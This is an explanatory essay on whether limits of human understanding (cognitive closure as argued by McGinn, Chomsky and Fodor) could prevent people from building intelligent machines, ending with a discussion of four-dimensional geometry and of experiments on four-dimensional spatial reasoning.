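# Could the limits of human understanding stop us from building intelligent machines?

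## The argument and its premises

Machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do the range of intellectual work that people do, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and drawing up plans. A machine could have it without being conscious. Disputes over whether any machine could be intelligent go back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that within fifty years people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Robert Horn and a team at Stanford later charted the literature. DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*, a page on a debate-mapping website, reports that the charts fill seven sheets and cover more than 800 arguments and over 300 thinkers.

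Most of the well-known objections are about the machine. It only shuffles symbols, say, or it has no body. A less familiar doubt is about the builders. Someone who holds it can grant that intelligence is a natural phenomenon and that a machine could in principle have it, and still wonder whether people are clever enough, or clever in the right way, to make one. Spelled out, the doubt becomes a short argument:

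1. Some domains have principles that human minds cannot discover.
2. The principles of intelligence may be such a domain.
3. Building an intelligent machine requires knowing those principles.
4. So humans may be unable to build an intelligent machine.

Here, knowing the principles means having a theory of intelligence that explains how systems in general become intelligent, in enough detail to design one. This is a demanding standard, and parents don't meet it even though they produce intelligent beings.

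If human minds cannot grasp the principles of intelligence, and no one can build an intelligent machine without knowing them, then humans will never build one. The conclusion depends on both suppositions. If intelligence were beyond our understanding but engineers could stumble on it, they could build the machine without anyone understanding it. If the theory were necessary but discoverable, building the machine would be a matter of work and time. The first premise listed, that some domains are beyond human understanding, makes the claim about intelligence more plausible, since a mind with no such limits could presumably understand intelligence too, but it does not show that intelligence is one of those domains.

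### Closure, mysteries and bias

Philosophers call a limit of this sort cognitive closure. The definition that others quote comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* On his definition, a type of mind is closed to a property exactly when its procedures for forming concepts could never give it a grasp of that property. It is closed to a theory exactly when they could never give it an understanding of the theory.

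Under this definition, closure applies to a type of mind (a rat's, a monkey's, a human's), not to an individual. McGinn considers the possibility that someone like Einstein will one day reframe a hard question and explain the answer to everyone else. A question that can be answered this way was never closed to humans. Closure is also a limit of the mind, and implies nothing about the nature of the property. Humans cannot see most of the electromagnetic spectrum, but the invisible parts are just as real. So a person can believe that intelligence is closed to us and still believe it is ordinary physics.

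McGinn also borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries, from *Reflections on Language* (1975). A problem is a question that a given kind of mind can in principle answer, and a mystery is a real question that it cannot. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) stresses that the division depends on the creature, so one species' problems could in principle be another's mysteries, and vice versa. He also sets aside issues and illusions, which are neither. An issue is a question, typically of ethics or politics, that no scientific theory is suited to settle. An illusion is a pseudo-question, or one whose wording suggests a kind of answer that does not exist.

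The last category could apply to intelligence, which may have no general principles, only many separate tricks. If so, "What are the principles of intelligence?" is an illusion in McGinn's sense, and our failure to answer it is not a sign of closure, because there are no principles for the mind to be closed to.

McGinn illustrates a mystery with an invented race of thinkers who can conceive of gaps between objects but not inside them, so they think of each object as continuous. They can still ask how it is possible to cut an object in two or squash it. In the example, the answer lies in atomic theory and the empty space between atoms, so they can never find it. The question seems deep and perhaps supernatural to them, though to us it is elementary science. Thinkers can therefore pose a question clearly without being able to answer it, so people's ability to ask how intelligence works does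 not show that they can find out.

Those thinkers suffer from a bias that leads to closure, but McGinn distinguishes the two. A bias is a feature of the mind that makes some questions hard for it. He pictures the mind as a collection of special-purpose faculties, like the tools on a Swiss army knife. When one faculty is unsuited to a job, another can sometimes do it clumsily. On the Chomskyan view he adopts, the human language faculty is tuned to languages with a certain structure and is poor at learning others, yet a person could learn one of those laboriously by treating it as a scientific puzzle. Bias amounts to closure only when no faculty can do the job. Closure does not require bias either, because a mind that was one undifferentiated learning device might still meet questions too complex for it.

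The argument about machines works only if human minds are closed to the theory of intelligence. If they are merely biased against it, the theory will be hard to find and will come late, and the most that follows is that intelligent machines may take a long time. By McGinn's own account, either bias or closure would produce immense difficulty and a sense of bafflement, so a long record of failure does not by itself show which one we face.

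### Ignorance of other kinds

Most of the reasons people fail to know things have nothing to do with closure. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) find three conditions for closure implicit in McGinn's work. The obstacle must lie in the knower's cognitive powers, hold in principle, and be complete, so that no true theory of the thing is available to the knower.

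Vlerick and Boudry's example of an obstacle outside the knower is the edge of the visible universe. Nobody on Earth can observe what lies beyond it because of where we are, and an alien of any intelligence would see no further from here. Chance is a similar obstacle. If a process is truly indeterministic, no mind can predict its outcome with certainty, and Vlerick and Boudry say that this would apply even to a hypothetical godlike one. Even a good deal of chance might not prevent a theory of intelligence, though. If luck plays some part in how a brain develops, nobody can forecast the exact brain, but the general principles might be as knowable as those of any other noisy process.

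The limit must hold in principle, so ignorance due to a lack of time, money or interest does not count. Nor does missing data that somebody could collect. Neuroscientists currently cannot say in detail how a human brain reaches a decision, partly because they cannot record enough of its activity at once. Better instruments would help with that, but not with an inability to form a necessary concept.

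Closure is different from undecidability in mathematics. A question is closed to us when it has an answer but our minds cannot form the ideas needed to state that answer, though some other kind of mind might find it easy. A statement is undecidable in a system of axioms when the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, the hypothesis that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that it is undecidable in the usual axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. Mathematicians understand every concept in the hypothesis, but they cannot derive it or its negation from those axioms, and neither could any other creature.

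Vlerick and Boudry, arguing against McGinn, distinguish being able to state a true theory (representational access) from having the sense of understanding it (psychological grasp). A builder plausibly needs only to be able to state the theory and work with it. Closure is therefore complete enough to threaten machine intelligence only if nobody can even write the theory down.

### What "may" can support

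The argument's conclusion is that humans *may* be unable to build an intelligent machine. It can't be stronger than that because the claim about intelligence is also qualified by "may". Concluding that humans *cannot* build one would require showing that intelligence is in fact closed.

Showing that something may be beyond human understanding gives little reason to believe that it is. McGinn recognizes this in his own case. After arguing that our minds could be closed to the link between brain and consciousness, he remarks that so far this is "just a possibility claim" and asks what positive reason there is to believe it. He then spends much of the paper trying to supply one, but his reason is specific to consciousness because it depends on what we can and cannot learn about it by looking inward or by studying the brain. Anyone who wants to say the same of intelligence needs a separate argument.

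Weakening the claim about builders, so that the argument says only that a theory of intelligence may be beyond our understanding and that builders may need one, also creates a problem. It does not follow that both may be true together, just as a coin that may land heads and may land tails cannot land both. For example, we might be unable to understand intelligence because it consists of a vast tangle of parts that no human theory could organise. But a blind process such as evolution might assemble such a tangle piece by piece, without any theory. The complexity that put the theory out of our reach would then also make it unnecessary.

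Rough numbers make the structure easier to see. All of those that follow are invented, and nobody should take them for estimates. Say there is a probability of 0.3 that the theory of intelligence is closed to human minds, and a probability of 0.2 that, if it is closed, builders cannot manage without it. The probability that closure stops them is the product:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

So a reader who takes closure quite seriously, giving it a 30 per cent chance, ends up with a 6 per cent chance that it prevents machine intelligence. The 0.2 has to be the probability that builders need the theory given that the theory is closed. If it were the overall probability that they need it, and we didn't know how that need was related to closure, the chance that closure prevents machine intelligence could be anywhere from 0 (if the two never occur together) to 0.2 (if builders need the theory only when it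 is closed).

The general claim about human limits has no separate factor in that calculation because the 0.3 already includes it. One could split the 0.3 into a 0.6 chance that some domains are closed to us and a 0.5 chance that, if so, intelligence is among them. If a philosopher proved that closed domains exist, the 0.6 would become 1 and the final figure would rise from 0.06 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Certainty that intelligence itself is closed would raise it only to 0.2. On these numbers, the weak point is the claim about what builders need, which philosophy about the limits of the mind cannot strengthen.

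The 0.06 covers only one obstacle, so the remaining 0.94 is not the probability of success. Builders might also fail because they lack money or computing power, or because governments stop them.

McGinn argues that because his thesis is not certain, it is rational for philosophers to go on acting as though it might be false, since giving up would throw away whatever chance of knowledge there is. An engineer who thought machine intelligence worth having could reason the same way, but would hardly need to if the probability that human limits prevent it were only six per cent.

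### Who holds which premise

The numbered argument is a reconstruction from the work of different writers, and none of those named here should be credited with the whole argument.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has come closest to the conclusion. In the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rodney Brooks*, he said that machines can certainly think, since people are machines and people think. He called whether we are able to build such machines a very different question, and said "maybe we're just not smart enough to build stuff like us." This was more a casual remark than an argument, and he offered no theory of which truths are out of reach.

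Brooks had also come close to claiming that builders need principles they do not have. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a blog post from about 2020, he likened the AI of the day to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Reaching the Moon takes rockets, however good aeroplanes become, and rockets rest on different principles and equations. Nobody had yet found the equivalent principles for intelligence. He expected the search to take a very long time but did not say that it must fail, so the post does not argue for closure. Both statements predate ChatGPT.

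The suggestion that humans might be unable to understand intelligence in particular appears mostly in the writing of people who reject it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, raise it in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider whether the principles of intelligence are too weird or too complicated for humans ever to comprehend, and think they are not. They also reject the argument's other premise, that builders need this understanding, because on their account recent AI systems came from "growing" them and owed little to any deeper understanding of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith do conclude that intelligent machines are impossible, but they argue from the limits of mathematical models.

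The remaining claim is that some domains are closed to human minds. Vlerick and Boudry list Chomsky, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel, and McGinn as its defenders, but they disagree on which domains are closed. Nagel argues that there could be properties we can never grasp, though McGinn thinks Nagel is more hopeful about consciousness than McGinn himself is. McGinn's list includes consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge, but not building machines. The claim closest to intelligence is a suggestion, which McGinn attributes to Chomsky, that the causes of human behaviour might be permanently mysterious to human investigators. That suggestion is about explaining people and leaves open what engineers could make.

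## Why some philosophers think human minds have fixed limits

Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn disagree about what humans can't understand, but they all start from the idea that the human mind is a product of biology, like a rat's, and a rat's mind plainly has limits. The strength of this argument depends on whether human minds are similar enough to rats' minds, given that people can talk and rats cannot.

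### Rats and prime numbers

With training, a rat can find its way through quite complicated mazes. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, an excerpt from a book of conversations between the two linguists, Chomsky describes a maze that no rat could learn. The rule is to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, such as the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh. A rat might memorise the turns of one such maze, but it would be lost at any junction beyond those it had practised. It has no concept of a prime number, and Chomsky thinks it can't be given one. He cites no experiment, but the claim is plausible.

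Humans also fail at things that other animals find easy. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, gives the example of ants and bees, which navigate in ways that people can match only sometimes, and only with sophisticated instruments. He therefore treats humans as another species with its own limits, rather than as the top of a scale, with rats near the bottom, where we might expect limits to disappear.

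The maze shows that some minds have limits. Chomsky extends the point to people by appealing to the way organisms grow. The genes that give a human embryo arms, legs and a mammal's eyes also prevent it from growing wings or an insect's eyes. He argues that if genes imposed no restrictions, the result would be a shapeless creature moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. He expects mental growth to work the same way, and calls it a truism that whatever gives a mind some abilities also denies it others.

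In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, Chomsky (2016) compares the brain to the gut's nervous system, which has about 100 million nerve cells in the small intestine alone and can run reflexes without input from the brain. People accept that the inherited structure of the gut's nervous system determines what it can and cannot do, and Chomsky sees no reason to treat the brain differently.

He is right up to a point. If the brain is an organ, it would be astonishing if it could do everything. But his anatomical examples support less than he claims. In the conversation with Moro, he says that we can run because we cannot fly, and that the ability to do one thing entails the inability to do another. Yet ducks can walk, swim and fly, although they walk badly. A body can combine abilities, but it performs each less well as a result. A mind that worked like this would be biased, understanding some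 subjects better than others, but it might still be able to understand them all.

### The science-forming faculty

Chomsky also has a more specific argument, about the human ability to do science, which he has called the science-forming faculty. Any set of data fits more than one theory. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 4. If each number is double the last, the next is 8. If the gaps grow by one each time, the next is 7. Infinitely many other rules also fit, and someone who took them all equally seriously could never predict anything. Scientists make progress because a few hypotheses seem natural to them and most of the others never occur to them.

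Chomsky takes this idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that people could not arrive at correct theories unless the mind limited them to a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". Chomsky's model is language, where a child hears a limited and messy sample of speech but still learns a full grammar. He attributes this to restrictions built into the language faculty. If science works the same way, he says, it follows "as a matter of simple logic" that the restrictions that allow us to reach quantum theory also keep us from reaching other theories, some of them perhaps true.

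A learner has to prefer some hypotheses to others, but it doesn't have to rule any out. It could give some credence to every rule on a very long list, and most to the simplest rules. After 1, 2, 4 it would expect 8 or 7. If the next numbers were 29 and 63, it would move on to rules it had barely considered. This learner could generalise from very little data, and no rule on its list would be permanently out of its reach. Chomsky partly allows for this possibility, since he says that some ideas may be completely inaccessible to us and others merely too remote for us to reach in practice. We might still find a remote theory with more time, more people or a lucky accident.

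Moro's own research illustrates the difference. In 2003 he and his colleagues published a brain-imaging experiment in which German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules of a type that no human language uses. One invented rule put the negative word a fixed number of words into the sentence. People learned both kinds of rule, but activity in Broca's area, a brain region closely involved in grammar, rose only as they got better at the real ones. If activity in Broca's area is a guide to what the language faculty is doing, people learned the invented rules by some other means.

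### Fodor's bounded minds and McGinn's parable

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argues that something in our own make-up constrains the kinds of problems human beings can solve, and hence the kinds of things we can know. He calls this thesis epistemic boundedness, and treats it separately from his best-known claim, that perception and language depend on modules, specialised systems that run largely without access to whatever else a person knows. He thinks that even a mind without modules would be bounded. It would still need some structure, because a thing with none, such as a brick, doesn't learn anything, and any structure makes some beliefs available and not others. There are therefore bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (Fodor, quoted by Maarten Boudry in The Conversation).

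Fodor discusses minds that cannot entertain a hypothesis because they lack the concepts to express it. The paper *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) takes up his idea and adds limits it calls syntactic, abductive and implementational. Roughly, a mind with a syntactic limit might have all the concepts it needs but be unable to combine them. A mind with an abductive limit might be able to state the right hypothesis but never propose it, and one with an implementational limit might run out of memory.

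The invented thinkers in McGinn's parable cannot conceive of gaps inside objects, but they don't seem to lack the necessary concepts. They know what a gap is, because they recognise gaps between objects, and presumably they know what it is for one thing to be inside another. Anyone who could combine those two ideas freely could think that a stone has gaps inside it, so McGinn has to stipulate that a quirk of their minds prevents this. He mentions similar cases, such as creatures who have no notion of a negative number or who can think only about the present.

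McGinn invented these creatures, so they are not evidence about human minds. Whether human thought has similar gaps depends partly on how freely people can combine the ideas they already have.

### Understanding things by their parts

McGinn has a guess about where the limits of human understanding lie, which he calls the CALM conjecture, short for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". He suggests that people understand a thing by breaking it into elements, then finding the rules by which the elements combine and the laws that connect one arrangement with another.

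A chemist explains how salt dissolves in this way. A salt crystal is a regular array of sodium and chloride ions. Water molecules pull ions off the surface and surround them, and the laws of electrical attraction determine how the arrangement changes from one moment to the next. Once someone follows the explanation, nothing more about dissolving seems mysterious. McGinn finds the same pattern in grammar, where words combine into sentences by rules, and in geometry, where complex figures are built from lines and planes.

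McGinn suggests that our minds make things intelligible by looking for parts and rules for combining them, and that we keep doing this with consciousness even though the method fails there. Pavlov (2024), in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, a Russian review of the debate over McGinn's position, describes one of his examples. Someone who imagines a red sphere can divide the experience into an experience of redness and an experience of roundness. But we can't make sense of dividing it further into nerve cells, because we cannot see how any number of cells would add up to an experience of red.

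He offers this as a working conjecture, and admits that he has nothing remotely comparable to what linguists know about grammar to support it. In a note, he says that quantum physics is puzzling just because it fails to fit the pattern, and that the same may be true of Newton's gravity, which could not be explained by rearranging parts in some medium. These examples are a problem for his conjecture, because physicists found both theories anyway, and both make accurate predictions. So a subject can resist this style of explanation and still have a theory that humans can discover. In those cases humans lack, at most, the sense of understanding, which Vlerick and Boudry distinguish from being able to state a true theory.

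### Whether language sets people apart

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the comparison with animals had an obvious flaw. As Boudry reports in The Conversation, Dennett said that a dog, which will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, cannot understand the question either. People can understand, discuss and improve the questions that supposedly defeat them. A question closed to humans in the way McGinn has in mind would be one that we understand perfectly well but can never answer, and the lives of dogs and rats provide no example of that.

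Dennett also argued from the open-endedness of language. English has endlessly many sentences, and a competent reader can in principle understand any of them. A library of every possible book would include the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in under 500 pages of short English sentences. If we can understand all the sentences, Dennett asked, couldn't we understand the book? The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further, calling it a conceptual truth that anyone who can formulate a problem can formulate its solution, because to understand a question is already to understand its possible answers. In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (*Minds and Machines*, 2016), Demircioglu quotes both arguments and defends McGinn against them.

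Neither argument is conclusive. The library must contain a best book on free will, but that book may not be any good. If the true account needs a concept that no series of English sentences can convey, the library doesn't contain that account. A reader can also follow each line of a long proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

Kriegel's principle works well for a question like "Is the door locked?", where anyone who understands the words knows the possible answers. It works less well for "What causes smallpox?" A doctor in 1800 understood that question but had no concept of a virus. Scientists formed the concept about a century later, so humans were capable of understanding the answer, but understanding the question had not been enough to provide it. On Demircioglu's account, understanding a question can require even less knowledge, since someone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time"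 has understood a question about space-time, however little else she knows about it.

Demircioglu's main reply defends the analogy between animals' cognitive limits and our own. An argument from analogy needs a relevant similarity, and Dennett and Kriegel hold that the similarity between people and animals is irrelevant here because animals cannot even understand the questions, while we can. Demircioglu answers that this objection covers only what he calls linguistic closure, where a creature fails to grasp something because grasping it requires understanding questions about it. Some animal closure may be non-linguistic, meaning that it has nothing to do with the ability to understand questions. If so, our having language is no reason to think we are exempt from that kind of closure, and the objection does not defeat the analogy.

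In a remark that Demircioglu quotes, Dennett granted that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal has language, so something else must explain the difference. Some other creature might then grasp things that we cannot, as the chimpanzee does compared with the dog.

Dennett could answer that language makes up for such shortcomings, whatever their cause. People cannot steer by polarised light as bees do, for instance, but they have described it, measured it and worked out how bees use it. The idea of non-linguistic closure does not rule out this answer, and Demircioglu does not claim much for the analogy. He compares it with an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they are lit by the sun and have moons. The resemblance was a fair reason to take the idea seriously, though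 nobody has yet confirmed life on any of them.

### Infinite but incomplete

Language allows people to think infinitely many thoughts, but Chomsky argues that this doesn't rule closure out. The physicist David Deutsch holds that progress is potentially unbounded now that people have learned to search for better explanations. David Albert, a philosopher of physics, explains Deutsch's view by saying that the capacities of a community with this method are, in the long run, literally infinite. Chomsky replies that something infinite can still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones.

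The even numbers are a simpler example. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on never ends. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, in the sense that we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and in general *n* with 2*n*, with nothing left over on either side. Yet the series contains no odd numbers. In the same way, a mind could keep having new thoughts for ever and still never have certain others.

The even numbers show that an infinite range can be incomplete, but whether the range of human thought is incomplete remains open. The whole numbers are also infinite, and they omit no whole number. We know that the even numbers are incomplete because we know the rule for membership, divisibility by 2, and can name a number that breaks it, such as 3. Nobody has found the rule that a thought must satisfy for a human to be able to think it. Nor can anyone give an example of a thought that breaks the rule,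 since giving the example would require thinking it.

Another of Chomsky's examples, that the integers do not include the real numbers, comes closer to proving that human thought leaves something out. Every sentence is a finite string of letters, so all sentences could in principle be listed, shortest first. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number. So however people assign meanings to sentences, some real numbers will have no sentence that picks them out. This limit applies equally to any creature that thinks in finite strings of symbols. It also concerns individual numbers whose digits follow no rule that the sentences can state. Being unable to name such a number is very different from being unable to discover the principles of a subject.

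### The trouble with naming an example

One clear example of a question that human minds are incapable of answering would prove that they have fixed limits, but finding one is harder than arguing that some must exist. Pavlov reports a common objection to McGinn: even if humans, like other animals, are bound to be incapable of understanding some parts of the universe, that is no reason to think consciousness is the most likely example.

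McGinn argues for his cases largely by elimination. Faced with something like consciousness, he says, philosophers try to reduce it to something more ordinary, accept it as a brute fact, bring in the supernatural, or deny that it exists. He thinks all four are hopeless and offers closure as a neglected alternative. But there may also be an ordinary explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

Voluntary action is one of the things Chomsky thinks may be a permanent mystery. In his conversation with Moro, he cites Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who study how the brain controls movement. They wrote that it is as if scientists were coming to understand the puppet and the strings but knew nothing about the puppeteer. Chomsky adds that there has been no progress on this question since classical Greece.

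Both arguments rely on a record of failure, which is weaker evidence than it looks because a merely hard question would produce one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 20 per cent confident that a question is closed, and thinks an answerable question would have an 80 per cent chance of still being unanswered today. Learning that the question is unanswered should raise her confidence only to about 24 per cent. If she had put that chance at 10 per cent, her confidence should rise to about 71 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how soon one should have expected an answer. More than two thousand years of failure to explain voluntary action is less conclusive than it sounds, because for nearly all of that time nobody could record the activity of a single nerve cell.

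People have also been wrong about what is unknowable. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but never their chemical composition. This was a reasonable belief, since nobody could fetch a piece of a star and astronomers had only its light to study. But a star's composition can be worked out from its light. Some twenty years before Comte wrote, Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the sun's spectrum without knowing what caused them. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element, when heated to a glowing gas, gives off light in its own set of lines, and that a cooler gas of the same element absorbs light at the same places. By matching these lines to the dark ones in the sun's spectrum, they could tell that the sun contains sodium and iron. Within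 a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars.

His mistake does not refute cognitive closure, because he would have understood the claim that a star contains iron and lacked only a way to check it. Chomsky describes a more relevant case, in which the ideas themselves were missing. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that chemical laws could not at present be reduced to physical laws. Chomsky says that they never could have been reduced to physics as it was then understood, and that chemistry and physics came together only after quantum theory had transformed physics. Someone who decided in 1900 that the chemical bond was a mystery for humans could have cited decades of failure, and would have been right that no existing concept could explain it. Chomsky tells the story as a warning that brain science may need an equally radical change. It is also a reason to doubt that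 a long failure to explain the mind marks a permanent limit.

Stories like these are a biased sample, though. If some questions are beyond our understanding, we will never have stories about answering them, so no number of success stories can show that we can answer every question. McGinn suggests that "science" is our name for the questions that suit our minds. If he is right, the successes of science show which questions we were able to answer but reveal very little about the rest.

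Better evidence would come from knowing how the mind works. In The Conversation, Boudry argues that to declare a question closed to human minds, one must know a good deal about both the subject and the mind, and know why the mind can never grasp the subject. Somebody who knew all that might be close to answering the question. Chomsky is more hopeful about finding the boundary, and thinks experiments on our inborn mental capacities could help. So far no experiment has identified a theory that humans cannot reach.

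## What our failure to picture a fourth dimension shows

Nobody can name a theory that humans cannot reach, but most people will admit that they cannot picture a fourth dimension of space. Three sticks can meet at a point so that each is at right angles to the other two, like the edges at the corner of a room. In a space with four dimensions, a fourth stick could stand at right angles to all three, but most people who try to imagine where it would go cannot. (Physicists often treat time as a fourth dimension, but that is a different idea.) If the mind fails so completely here, perhaps it also fails to understand free will, consciousness or the principles of intelligence.

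### Pinker, McGinn and *Flatland*

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this comparison in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He argues that natural selection shaped our minds to solve problems that mattered to our ancestors' survival, not to answer every question we can ask. We cannot hold ten thousand words in short-term memory, see ultraviolet light or mentally rotate an object in a fourth dimension, and perhaps we cannot solve the puzzles of free will and sentience either. *Pinker's Naturalism*, a profile on the science and philosophy website Closer To Truth, reports his later view. He bets that our trouble with consciousness comes from the way our minds work, but allows that a future "Darwin or Einstein of consciousness" might clear it up.

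Pinker's list includes both mental feats and questions. Rotating an object in the mind is something a person does, like juggling, whereas free will is a puzzle that needs an answer. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have measured its wavelengths. Someone who fails at the mental rotation may still know exactly where every part of the object would end up. Pinker's examples of mental feats we can't perform therefore don't show that there are questions we can't answer.

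McGinn has a version that avoids this problem. Some of the creatures he imagines "cannot form concepts of three-dimensional space". Lacking a concept is worse than lacking a picture, because someone with no concept of a third dimension couldn't ask how many corners a cube has. But these creatures are not much like us, because humans do have a concept of four-dimensional space, and mathematicians have worked with it since the nineteenth century.

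The best-known version, Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884), is older than either of these. Its narrator is a square who lives in a plane. When a sphere passes through his world, he sees only its cross-section, a circle that appears from nowhere, grows, shrinks and vanishes. The sphere tries to explain the third dimension to him by arithmetic. A moving point traces a line with two ends, and a moving line traces a square with four corners, so a moving square must trace something with eight. The square doesn't believe this until the sphere lifts him out of the plane and he sees a solid. He then continues the series and asks about the sixteen-cornered thing that a moving cube would trace in a fourth dimension. The sphere replies that there is no such place and that the idea is inconceivable.

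In this scene, the square correctly arrives at sixteen without ever seeing a four-dimensional object, while the sphere, who can picture more than the square can, gets the question wrong. This suggests that we can reason correctly about things we can't picture, which is more hopeful than the usual reading of *Flatland* as a lesson in how much may lie beyond us.

### Calculating without a picture

The square could have gone much further. We can give each point in a cube with sides of length 1 a list of coordinates, one for each dimension. The corners are the points whose coordinates are all either 0 or 1, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) in three dimensions and from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1) in four. Since each coordinate of a corner has two possible values, a cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

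An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate. Each corner has *n* coordinates, so *n* edges meet there. Multiplying *n* by the number of corners, 2ⁿ, counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges.

The main diagonal runs from one corner to the opposite one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of its length is the sum of 1² for each of the *n* dimensions, so its length is √*n*.

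Rotations are easier to generalise to more dimensions if we think of an object as turning in a plane, rather than around an axis as we usually do. A rolling wheel, for example, carries each point on its rim up and down and forward and back, but not sideways. Each pair of axes gives one plane in which an object can turn, and *n* axes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

The table gives the values for an ordinary cube and for its four-dimensional counterpart, the hypercube.

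| | Formula | Cube (*n* = 3) | Hypercube (*n* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 2ⁿ | 8 | 16 |
| Edges | *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 12 | 32 |
| Main diagonal | √*n* | about 1.73 | 2 |
| Planes of rotation | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 3 | 6 |

One surprising result is that the longest diagonal of a four-dimensional hypercube is exactly twice as long as its side, so the centre is as far from each corner as neighbouring corners are from each other. In an ordinary cube, the centre is closer to the corners, at about 0.87 of a side.

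Some facts about higher dimensions can't be found by continuing a pattern from lower ones. There are five regular solids in three dimensions, including the cube. By 1852 the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had worked out that there are six such shapes in four dimensions and only three in each dimension after that. He had to prove this without being able to see the shapes he was counting.

### Turning a left-hand glove into a right-hand one

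A left-hand glove and its right-hand partner match in every length and angle, but however we turn one, it will never fit exactly into the space the other occupied. (Turning it inside out doesn't count, since that bends the glove.) In four dimensions, rotation alone would be enough.

Call the fourth coordinate *w*, and let ordinary space be the part of four-dimensional space where *w* = 0. A left-hand glove lying in ordinary space is then a collection of points (*x*, *y*, *z*, 0). Now turn the glove in the plane of the *x* and *w* axes. A turn through an angle θ leaves *y* and *z* as they were and gives the other two coordinates new values:

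*x*′ = *x* cos θ − *w* sin θ

*w*′ = *x* sin θ + *w* cos θ

For a half turn, cos θ is −1 and sin θ is 0, so (*x*, *y*, *z*, *w*) goes to (−*x*, *y*, *z*, −*w*). Every point of the glove starts and ends with *w* = 0, so the glove is back in ordinary space. But each *x* has changed sign, as it would in a mirror, so the glove is now a right-hand glove.

Suppose the tip of the thumb starts at (3, 2, 1, 0), measured in centimetres. After a quarter turn it is at (0, 2, 1, 3), and after a half turn it is at (−3, 2, 1, 0). Throughout the turn it stays √14 (about 3.7) centimetres from the origin. The distance between any two points of the glove also stays the same, so the glove doesn't stretch or tear.

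We can use the equations to work out what a bystander would see. During the turn, a point that started in ordinary space has *w*′ = *x* sin θ, which is zero only if *x* is zero. So nearly all of the glove would vanish as soon as it began to turn, leaving only the slice where *x* = 0. That slice would stay still until the half turn was complete, when the whole glove would reappear as its mirror image.

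The same thing is easy to picture one dimension down. If you cut a letter F out of card and lay it on a table, no amount of sliding and spinning will produce a backward F. You have to pick it up and turn it over. A creature living in the surface of the table couldn't picture turning the F over, but it could use the same equations to work out the result.

We cannot picture the glove's rotation, but we can prove what it does, locate the thumb at every moment and predict what a witness would report. Our inability to picture it is therefore not a lack of knowledge about it.

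### Experiments on four-dimensional judgement

Pinker may also be wrong that people can't do the mental rotation. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) had five adults play a maze game, typically for fifteen minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each maze was a corridor with three right-angle bends. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one up or down, and one in the fourth dimension, whose two directions the researchers called "hot" and "cold". The screen showed what a person would see if light travelled in straight lines through a four-dimensional space, with things on the hot side tinted red and things on the cold side tinted blue. At the end of the corridor, the player had to point straight back at the entrance, which was out of sight. The program then showed the player how far off they were.

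Pointing at random would give an average error of 90 degrees. Doing better than that doesn't prove much, because a player could do so using only ordinary spatial skills. Aflalo and Graziano therefore simulated a player who kept perfect track of three of the four stretches and ignored the other one. This player's average error was 28 degrees. Over their last ten mazes, four of the five people did clearly better, averaging between 7.6 and 16.8 degrees. The fifth was still at 28.1 degrees after about 160 attempts. One of the successful players had been stuck at around 46 degrees for more than a hundred mazes before improving to 15.7.

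Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain navigates by general rules for handling distances and turns, which it can learn to apply to other spaces, rather than by a built-in map of three-dimensional space. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), a review of this research, reports the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang's objection that players could solve the maze algebraically, without mentally representing a four-dimensional space.

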